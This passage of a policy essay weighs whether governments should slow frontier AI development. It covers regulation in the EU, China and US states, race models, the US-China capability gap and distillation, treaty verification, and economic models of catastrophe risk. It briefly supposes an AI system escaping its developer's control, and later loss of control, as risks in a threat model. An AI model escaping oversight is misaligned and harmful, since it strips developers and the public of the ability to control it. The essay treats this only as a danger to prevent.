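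The effect on pace is uncertain. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5. Fable 5.2 followed 69 days later. The suspension might account for the longer first interval, but a 15-day difference could easily be chance. Foreign researchers at Anthropic also temporarily lost access to the company's best released models, which may have slowed their work a little.

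Ramzanali and Lenhart note that officials and companies settled both the Anthropic and OpenAI cases through informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Anthropic made a similar complaint, although it supports a legal power to block unsafe releases. The main argument for this approach is speed. The government stopped access to a model within hours, which an agency that had to hold hearings first could not have done.

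### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules. Developers must document how they built a model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. They must also evaluate the most powerful models for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025.

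The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, do not yet apply. The EU postponed them in July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Most will apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices from August 2028. They can't yet have had much effect on how AI is used, except through companies that prepared early.

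European regulation has led companies to delay or withhold some AI products in Europe, as critics often point out, but Meta and Google still trained the underlying models. In 2023 Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU about four months later than in the United States, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming models that handle both images and text in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and Apple delayed a set of AI features there because of an EU competition law. All three decisions came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and they mostly concerned privacy and competition law.

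The summaries of training data are a fairly clear case of the Act changing what developers do. Before the Act, leading companies had been publishing less and less about their data, and they had little commercial reason to publish more. Publishing a summary does not in itself make a model safer. The summaries could change what companies train on if copyright holders used them to sue, but that effect would be hard to separate from the effect of the many copyright cases already in American courts.

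### China's rules on chatbots

China's measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies' in-house research. Chatbots that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after officials approved it and several competitors. Regulation probably delayed the general release of this first group of chatbots by months. By the end of 2024, the authorities had registered about 300 services.

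China's rules have also redirected AI development, more measurably than any Western law has. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to test their models with at least 2,000 questions on topics such as political content, discrimination and privacy. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. Developers have trained their models accordingly. Some Chinese models avoid questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings even when run abroad.

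This shows that a government can set numerical limits on a model's answers and get companies to meet them. Because much of the standard concerns censorship, we can't conclude that such limits would make AI safer. China also has much more control over companies than most governments do. The rules did not visibly stop Chinese developers from improving their models, but no one knows how much more they would have achieved with the time they spent on political compliance.

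### American state laws and the work companies already did

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Ramzanali and Lenhart wrote on 2 December that an Illinois law would soon make frontier developers hire independent auditors, and that California would soon begin to approve and oversee such organisations. These audits can't have affected development yet.

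Most of the safety frameworks are older than the laws. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind in 2024. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and Meta and xAI published theirs in early 2025. The laws therefore didn't lead to the idea of these frameworks, or to the creation of most of the teams that carry them out.

Government action has produced some new paperwork. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53, mostly based on its existing practices. The law newly requires companies to follow their published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. But it lets them weaken a framework if they publish the change and give a reason. A million dollars is also trivial to a company that earns billions, so bad publicity is probably the larger deterrent.

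*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the UK government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 but refrained from regulating frontier development. Companies still cooperated with the institute, which has since been renamed, and it was one of the outside groups that tested Fable 5's safeguards before release. Testing teams can therefore do useful work without a law requiring companies to admit them, but a company can withdraw voluntary access when the results become inconvenient.

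Comparing Britain with the EU can't isolate the effect of the EU's AI Act, because the same few companies sell nearly the same models in both places. If the Act made OpenAI test a model more carefully, British users would benefit too, and the comparison would show no difference. Comparisons between US states have the same problem. A future study might compare developers just above and just below California's revenue threshold, as Aghion and colleagues did with French firms of about 50 employees, but far too few companies are near the threshold now.

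### Do compliance costs and a patchwork of laws hold back innovation?

The Cato Institute argues that state AI laws do the most harm by keeping new products from being developed. AI can be useful in almost every industry, so one badly designed rule might hold back drug research, tutoring and factory automation at the same time. The rules could also differ in every state. Cato reports that state legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024, and it is most concerned about laws that regulate the models themselves. For example, dozens of small businesses objected to a Colorado law that makes developers and users identify and reduce possible harms in advance.

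The number of AI bills makes regulation look like a much bigger problem than it is. By Cato's own account, fewer than 100 of the 600 bills became law, and many of the state laws it describes set up studies or deal with fake pornography and election videos. Colorado postponed its law in 2025 before it took effect, so there were no measured costs at that point.

Cato also worries that companies will adapt their products everywhere to California's rules because its market is so large. This is a reasonable complaint about one state's influence, but it partly answers the complaint about a patchwork, because companies don't need fifty versions of a product if they follow the strictest rules everywhere. A patchwork burdens companies most when obeying one state's law means breaking another's. The disclosure laws in California and New York are similar enough that one set of documents could meet most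 of the requirements of both.

The costs also depend heavily on whom a law covers. If compliance with the frontier laws took 20 full-time staff at $500,000 each, it would cost $10 million a year, or 2% of revenue for a company just over California's threshold and about 0.1% for one that earns $10 billion. A start-up that uses AI to screen job applications doesn't have to comply with those laws, but it may be subject to several states' rules on hiring. Cato's argument is therefore much stronger against broad rules on use than against the frontier laws, as the losses of small apps after the GDPR also suggest.

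Congress could replace the state laws with a single national one. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have done this for disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. They report that critics thought the bill set too high a standard for blocking a dangerous model. A national law would end the conflicts between state rules, but researchers would lose the variation they need to find out which rules work.

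## Would rivals move ahead if one country slowed down?

Opponents of a slowdown usually point to China. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the US was "leading China on AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way, TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The objection has three premises:

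- Rivals would not slow down.
- They could then take the lead.
- Their lead would be worse than the risk that the slowdown avoided.

The objection fails if any of these three claims is false. All three also depend on how competition affects how careful developers are, which economists and philosophers have tried to model.

### Why competitors take less care

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, if they don't care who succeeds, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

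Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that takes slightly less care raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

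s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With more teams, each one is less likely to win and so loses less by being careless.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the gap between the best two determines how much care the winner takes. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5, the runner-up has 1.1, and enmity is 1. The leader chooses a safety level of only 0.4, because if it took more care, the runner-up could win by taking almost none. The chance of disaster is then 60%. If the leader were ahead by 0.8, the chance would be 20%.

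The table gives the average chance of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less hostility helps a lot. With enmity at 0.5, the 60% for five uninformed teams falls to 20%.

In this model, more information never makes the race safer than complete ignorance, a surprising result for anyone who wants companies to disclose more. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in a preliminary draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, partly attribute this to the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. When luck also matters, they find that public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. They think uncertainty about Germany's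 progress was one reason the United States kept developing the atomic bomb, even though some physicists feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere.

The model is far too simple to predict the chance of an AI disaster, but it helps show what a national law can do. If a law stops American companies from undercutting one another on safety, they still face some pressure from foreign rivals. How much depends on how far ahead the American companies are.

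### Would rivals refuse to slow down?

Koonin expects rivals to move ahead if one country slows down. He argues that countries keep international promises when this takes little sacrifice and break them when it takes a lot, as he thinks they did with agreements on greenhouse gases. He expects limits on AI to be even harder to maintain, because a country that falls behind gives up military power as well as income. AI's benefits are also unusually broad. Most countries lost little by not having nuclear weapons, but slower AI could mean slower progress in cancer diagnosis and farming, and many voters would object. Since nobody could reliably check which AI models other countries were training, he concludes that limits would mainly restrain open, law-abiding countries.

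This is a good reason not to expect a government to slow down as a favour to others. Chinese officials have shown no interest in doing so, and called the September appeals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar. But greenhouse gases are an imperfect comparison, because most of the damage from one country's emissions happens elsewhere, whereas an AI system that escaped its developer's control could do its worst damage at home. A government that believed in this danger would have a selfish reason to slow its own companies, whatever other governments did.

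Chinese developers could also slow down without choosing to, if they depend on following American ones.

### How far behind are Chinese developers?

In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American progress.

The lower figure is based mainly on work by Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability. For each day, Epoch measures how long ago the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model on that day. From 2023 to the end of 2025, this gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat the original GPT-4. The scores are uncertain by a few points, so the dates on which models match each other are uncertain too. Epoch also dates models by their release. ChinaTalk would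 add about two months to the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models unreleased for longer than Chinese companies do.

The estimates have changed since then. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a joint US and British government assessment put the model closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* later reported that the gap could grow to nine months as American restrictions on chips and on copying took effect. A lag of about half a year seems a reasonable summary, though it is shorter for some skills than others.

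### How much do they depend on American progress?

The estimate of 13 to 14 months comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP). According to ChinaTalk, IFP started from the 16-fold American advantage in computing power, which already counts the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP then estimated, from how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.

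A rough check gives a similar answer. A company with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would reach the leader's current level once its effective compute had grown 16-fold. That would take nearly 14 months at the 11-fold yearly growth implied by the DeepMind figures, or less than 11 months with DeepMind's higher estimate of algorithmic progress.

IFP then estimated that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. Subtracting this from 13 months leaves a lag of 6.5 months, close to the one Epoch AI measured. This agreement is only weak support for the estimate, because anything else that helped Chinese companies make up for having fewer chips would also narrow the gap. If they have better engineers or more smuggled chips than IFP assumed, a slower American frontier would hurt them less. IFP also had few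 experiments on which to base its distillation estimate.

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a similar estimate from Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, who thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, though he may be relying on much the same evidence. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, strongly disagrees, arguing that distillation is useful but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds the effects mixed and hard to measure. ChinaTalk's author thinks total dependence is a little above 6.5 months, because Chinese companies also gain from American research and second-hand training data.

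Sources agree more that imitating the leaders is a poor way to overtake them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for companies with little computing power to keep up. They can copy the leaders' innovations, learn from the leaders' models, or develop better algorithms and data than the leaders. Only the third could put them in front. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. His reported reason was that distillation would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it hard to surpass Claude.

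### How much delay could the American lead pay for?

If American progress fell to half its speed and Chinese progress didn't change, Chinese companies that started 7 months behind would catch up after 14 months. By then, the Americans would have lost 7 months of progress to the slowdown.

But the closer Chinese companies got, the less they would have to follow. If they relied entirely on their own resources, which put them 14 months behind, they would take 28 months to draw level, and American companies could give up 14 months of progress before then. The lead could therefore allow between 7 and 14 months of delay, or slightly more if unreleased models add to it. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. One year is possible if Chinese developers depend heavily on American ones, but two years would probably require China to slow down as well. Tighter chip controls might allow a little more delay.

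These calculations assume that a slowdown must end when the rival catches up, but many American officials would want to end it well before then. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks this is partly because they exaggerate China's other advantages. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but doesn't have enough advanced chips to use the extra power for AI. Researchers aren't leaving America in large numbers either. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. If officials always want a larger lead before they slow down, they will never slow down.

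### Limits on inputs and delays in release

A limit on computing reduces the American lead directly, but by less than people might expect. If a 16-fold advantage in computing gives a 13-month lead, each halving of American computing shortens the lead by a little over three months.

| American computing given up | Remaining advantage | Lead it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16-fold | 13 months |
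| Half | 8-fold | 10 months |
| Three-quarters | 4-fold | 6.5 months |
| 90% | 1.6-fold | 2 months |

These leads don't account for what Chinese companies would gain by following, and they would take time to appear. A cut of half seems small enough to keep some of the lead, which supports ChinaTalk's view that limits on inputs would shrink the lead without eliminating it. A 90% cut seems too deep for that, and the AI Futures rule that leaves companies 5% of their computing for ordinary research could mean a cut of about that size.

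Delays in release work differently, because American companies keep improving their models in private. Suppose an American company releases a model as soon as it finishes training, and a Chinese company matches it seven months later. Now suppose a law makes the American company wait six months before release. If the Chinese company can't start catching up until it can study the released model, it will match the model 13 months after training, and the true American lead will grow. If it doesn't need the American model, it will still match it seven months after training. That is only one month after the model's release, so the race will look closer even though the true lead hasn't changed.

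The delay does not directly help China overtake the United States in either case. It could help indirectly if American companies lost so much income that they cut their research, although ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost sales would go to Chinese competitors. A release delay protects the American lead mainly because it barely slows American development, which is a drawback for people who fear the technology itself.

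### Open-weight models and companies that move

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. An American rule can keep a dangerous American model off the market, but an open-weight model with similar abilities might appear a few months later, possibly with weaker safeguards.

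This greatly limits how well a release rule can prevent misuse by criminals. Hospitals and software companies could still use those months to repair weaknesses that the new model had found. If Chinese developers depend on American progress, slowing the American frontier would also delay the free models that follow it.

Koonin adds that an AI company could escape national supervision by moving abroad or by publishing its models. Banks rarely do this because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. He gives no example of a frontier developer that has moved, and moving would be difficult because the developer would have to find chips, electricity and staff elsewhere. It would also still want American customers. A government could apply its rules to any company that sells in the country, as the EU does, and use export law to control which chips the company could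 take abroad. Relocation is a more serious problem for rules on small companies or individual researchers, who need little more than a rented computer. Publishing a model is easier than moving a company, and a developer could use it to avoid a law that regulated only sales.

### Would a rival's lead be worse?

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Anthropic would benefit from policies that keep American companies ahead, but the worry that an authoritarian government could have the most powerful AI is still reasonable. Koonin shares this worry and calls regulation that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication".

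The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries don't become safer by dropping safety rules to win a race. He thinks the opposite view depends on three false assumptions: that the lead would last, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that racing without them would improve national security. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

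That figure is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's estimates, because the gap between two models' scores shrinks as both approach the top score on a test, even if one model is still seven months behind the other. If rivals catch up quickly, a country can't build a lasting lead by racing, but it could also quickly lose its lead by slowing down. Abiri is more persuasive on security. If other countries acquire each new ability about six months after the United States does, faster American progress also lets terrorists or hostile governments use that ability sooner.

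His argument concerns rules such as model testing and checks on orders of synthetic DNA, which might delay a company by days or weeks. It doesn't show that the United States could safely give up a year of progress. That depends on how the danger of an AI disaster compares with the danger of a Chinese lead. Suppose a slowdown would cut the risk of a disaster from 10% to 5% but raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 20%. The slowdown would be worthwhile only if a Chinese lead were less than half as bad as the disaster. Most people would accept that trade if "disaster" means that everyone dies, but many wouldn't if it means a very expensive cyberattack. The slowdown would also be less worthwhile if Chinese developers were more careless than American ones, because losing the lead would then bring back some of the risk that the slowdown had removed.

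### Agreements between companies

American companies could reduce the pressure to cut corners by agreeing to slow down together. Amodei's September essay called for something like this, and the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) suggest that the essay began a new phase in the debate. But competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to produce less or hold back products, because such agreements usually leave customers paying more for something worse.

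An agreement between AI companies to slow down could break competition law even if it were meant to improve safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after they and Daimler agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers' agreement held back a safety technology, while an AI pact would be meant to give safety research more time. However, an AI pact would also limit technical competition.

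Companies run much less risk of violating competition law if they share information about dangerous incidents or develop common safety tests than if they agree on the date of the next training run. Congress could solve most of the problem by requiring a slowdown or by exempting certain agreements. Competition law is therefore mainly an obstacle to a slowdown that companies arrange among themselves, and companies that want one have a reason to ask for legislation.

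### Two treaties and the problem of checking

Countries can also agree to slow down together, but each must be able to tell whether the others have complied. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and none of them resumed such tests. They could hardly test in the atmosphere in secret, because the others could detect the radioactive debris from far away. The three governments had also tried to ban underground tests, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes, but they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. They left those tests out of the treaty and continued them for decades. France and China didn't sign. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

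The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it doesn't provide for inspections. A country can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials publicly raised suspicions the next year, but Russia didn't admit to the programme until 1992, after a senior scientist had defected and described it. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's leaders, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their abandoned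 sites.

Verification can't fully explain the difference in compliance. Atmospheric tests were also unpopular because they spread fallout, and the nuclear powers could keep improving their weapons by testing underground. Still, the biological weapons case shows how easily a government can break a ban when the forbidden work looks like legitimate industry and nobody has a right to inspect it.

Koonin argues that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear or biological weapons. Enriching uranium takes large plants and special materials, and even a biological weapons programme may leave traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA or an unexplained vaccination campaign. He thinks AI training leaves nothing comparable. This is true of small models trained on rented computers, but another country could use satellites to find the huge data centres that the largest training runs need. It would still need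 inspectors or monitoring equipment inside to learn whether the chips were being used to serve customers or to train a new model.

Koonin recommends narrower agreements instead, for example against using AI to design biological weapons or attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. More governments might accept these agreements, since governments would give up little of value by signing them. But compliance would be even harder to check than with a limit on large training runs, because the same chips could be used to design either a vaccine or a weapon.

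A treaty that slowed frontier AI would also need much faster inspections than past arms control treaties did. Russia took 13 years after the Sverdlovsk leak to admit what the laboratory was for. A country that secretly resumed training could have a better model within months, so inspectors would have to notice the training within weeks.

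## How much caution is justified before any catastrophe has happened?

Frontier AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. To judge whether governments are doing too little to prevent one, we need to know how strongly this suggests that the risk is low, and how much it is worth giving up to avoid a harm whose probability nobody can measure.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance, p, of happening every year, and each year is independent of the others. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often rule out any value of p that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't rule out is

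p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Quiet years | Highest yearly risk not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

ChatGPT appeared about four years ago, and four years without a catastrophe is too short a record to rule out even a very high yearly risk. If the risk were 53% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time. The record isn't evidence that the risk is that high, and someone with other good reasons to think it is tiny can still think so.

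Even these limits are too reassuring for AI, because the formula assumes the danger is the same every year. We learn little about the models of 2027 from a quiet year with those of 2023. If the danger doubles every year, half of a century's danger comes in its last year, and a hundred quiet years can't rule out a 95% risk in the next one. If it grows by only 10% a year, the upper limit on the next year's risk after a hundred quiet years is 26%, compared with 3% if the danger never changes.

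A record without catastrophe is much more useful when it is very long and the danger is stable. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural events have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in a given year. The estimate draws on evidence about natural catastrophes over very long periods and on how long other mammal species survive. Nobody can make a similar estimate for a technology that is a few years old.

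### Can survivors trust their own past?

A record with no catastrophes can also be misleading because people can only look back on events that left survivors. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom make this argument in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Suppose 100 planets each have a 50% chance of a giant asteroid impact, and such an impact kills everyone nine times out of ten. On average, 50 planets will have no impact, 45 will lose all their inhabitants, and 5 will have an impact that some people survive. Only 5 of the 55 planets that still have people, or 9%, will have an impact in their past. People who took 9% as the true chance would underestimate it more than fivefold. This bias grows with the chance that an event kills everyone, and disappears when that chance is zero.

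Critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), deny that this makes the historical record a biased guide to risk. A common reply is that survival is itself evidence of lower risk. If another 100 planets each have only a 1% chance of an impact, about 99 of them will have none, compared with 50 in the dangerous group. Someone who thought she was equally likely to live in either group, and then found no impact in her planet's past, should put the chance that she lives on a safer planet at about 66% (99 ÷ 149). The record misleads survivors on the dangerous planets, but there are fewer of them. The philosopher John Leslie compared this to a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. He could never have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose.

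The critics' reply seems convincing, but the dispute matters little for frontier AI. The record is so short that it proves almost nothing whichever side is right, and many of the feared disasters, such as a huge cyberattack, would leave plenty of survivors to record them.

### An example of expected loss

Since the record can't settle how likely a catastrophe is, a government has to rely on an estimate and weigh it against the cost of acting. Suppose a one-year delay to the most capable AI systems would cost $1 trillion in lost income, and safety work during that year would cut the chance of a $50 trillion disaster from 5% to 3%. The delay would reduce the expected loss by

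(0.05 − 0.03) × $50 trillion = $1 trillion

so it would just pay for itself. These numbers are invented, but they give a standard for judging under-response. A government that believed them would be doing too little if it refused a similar delay costing $100 billion, but it could reasonably refuse one costing $5 trillion.

| Size of the disaster | Cut in risk that would justify a $1 trillion delay |
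|---|---|
| $500 billion | No cut is large enough |
| $10 trillion | 10 percentage points |
| $50 trillion | 2 percentage points |
| $8,000 trillion | About 0.01 percentage points |

The last row is the death of all 8 billion people, with each life valued at $1 million. People who disagree about slowing AI may therefore agree on how likely AI is to cause harm but have very different harms in mind.

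The benefit of a delay depends on how much it reduces the risk, rather than on how large the risk is. If researchers learned nothing during the year, the same 5% chance of disaster would arrive a year later. At a 4% annual discount rate, postponing an expected loss of $2.5 trillion by a year would save about $0.1 trillion, a tenth of the delay's cost.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

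Waiting can be worthwhile even when going ahead looks good on average. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing $10 trillion in benefits, and a 10% chance of causing $50 trillion in damage. Nobody can withdraw it after its release. Releasing it now is worth $4 trillion on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50). If waiting a year costs $1 trillion of the benefits but reveals whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth $8.1 trillion on average (0.9 × 9), because nobody releases the technology if it turns out to be dangerous.

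*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this idea to a whole economy. Each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some of the industries that have switched by then can't switch back. People become less worried as years pass without a disaster. In one example, they start out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, their estimate falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

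In this example, industries should switch gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. If the new technology would let the economy grow by 2.6% a year instead of 2%, the full switch should take about 40 years. If it would allow 3.8% growth, the switch should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because the distant future is worth so much that losing a few early years matters little. When possible damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth justifies faster adoption instead.

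In the model, companies switch to the new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it has a better record.

Their results depend heavily on the assumption that the danger becomes apparent at the same speed however many industries use the technology, so waiting loses no information. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more. The model also assumes that the technology keeps improving while its use is delayed, so it is a stronger argument for gradual deployment than for slower development.

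People can discover some dangers only by building or using a technology, which economists call learning by doing. In the earlier example, suppose waiting reveals nothing, but a year of use at a tenth of full scale reveals whether the technology is safe. The trial brings a tenth of the year's benefits if the technology is safe and a tenth of the damage if it isn't. The trial is worth about $7.7 trillion (0.9 × 9.1 − 0.1 × 5), far more than an immediate full release, while waiting without a trial would be worth only $3.1 trillion. Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 on similar grounds, because he thinks researchers needed more capable models to study their dangers.

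### The case for an adaptive speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. The company learns which as the scale grows and as time passes, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. The regulator caps the scale at each date and changes the cap when new evidence arrives. The company pays nothing below the cap and may never exceed it. The right cap is the scale the regulator would choose if she controlled the technology herself, using only what she knows.

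Their first theorem is that no policy has a better worst case for society than this adaptive speed limit, though others might do better if the regulator happened to guess correctly what the company knew or wanted. The argument assumes the company is more willing to take risks than society is. If the company goes slower than the cap, its reason for caution must therefore be strong enough that society benefits from the slower pace too.

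The second theorem shows that when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only policy that offers this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later. This matters because a threat to punish companies in five years is less credible if the government would prefer to drop it when the time comes.

These results assume that the company can't reverse a technology once it has scaled it up, that it is more willing to take risks than society is, and that the regulator can see the scale and enforce the cap. These assumptions fit a few large American developers fairly well if inspectors have access to their data centres. But the model includes only one company. If a foreign rival can raise the world's level of AI by itself, a cap on one developer no longer controls the danger.

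The theorems also don't determine where to set the limit, because a very loose cap and a very strict one could both be right, depending on what the regulator believes. They support limits that change with evidence rather than a fixed pause. The legal waiting period that Amodei proposed would be such a limit only if officials lengthened or shortened it as they learned more.

### How much risk is growth worth?

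In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept for much faster growth. From the amounts Americans pay to avoid danger, he estimates that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. If AI raised consumption by 10% a year but carried a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone, the expected loss would equal 6% of consumption (1% × 6), less than the 10% gain, so using AI would be worthwhile. At a 2% risk, the loss would be 12%, and people should stop at once.

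In Jones's model, if AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should stop using it once they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as they get richer. If every doubling of income adds equally to well-being, they should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling, which Jones thinks is more realistic, they should stop much earlier, after four and a half years in his middle case. By then they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

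In a second version, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. Risk aversion here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| | Lifespans don't change | AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, risk aversion of 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| Unlimited consumption, risk aversion of 2 | 7.1% | 30% |
| 10% growth, risk aversion of 3 | 1.9% | 27% |
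| Unlimited consumption, risk aversion of 3 | 2.6% | 27% |

Even unlimited wealth would justify only a small risk of catastrophe from AI, because people who are already well off gain little from consuming more. If AI also helped people live longer, they could reasonably accept a much larger risk, because they would be risking years of life to gain years of life.

The large figures compare using AI now with never using it, and leave out the option of making it safer first. If a few years of research could cut the risk from 25% to 5%, it would be reckless to accept 25%. Jones acknowledges this and says it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, extends his model to include pauses and, after a 2025 correction to its code, finds that some pause is best in certain cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse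 than the certain death of a tenth of the population. People who consider the chance of extinction worse should accept less risk.

### Can faster growth make people safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that halting progress is not necessarily safe. Suppose the world is in a dangerous stage with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and at the present rate of progress it will take 50 years to reach a safer one. The chance of reaching it without a catastrophe is about 61%. If progress were twice as fast, the dangerous stage would last 25 years and the chance would be 78%. If progress stopped, the danger would continue until a catastrophe eventually happened.

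They also argue that richer societies will pay more for safety, because their members have more to lose and miss the money less. Risk could therefore rise as technology advances and then fall, as some kinds of pollution have. However, a modest acceleration improves the odds of survival only slightly. In their main simulation, the yearly risk today is 0.1% and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A ten-year leap forward adds only about 0.7 percentage points to that chance.

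The argument for speed works best when the danger comes from technologies that already exist, as with nuclear weapons. If the danger comes from developing each new technology, speed may not change the risk, and it increases the risk if developing several at once is more dangerous than developing them one at a time. Losing control of AI seems closer to the second kind of danger, because each more capable model is a new experiment, and companies that train models faster have less time to study each one before the next.

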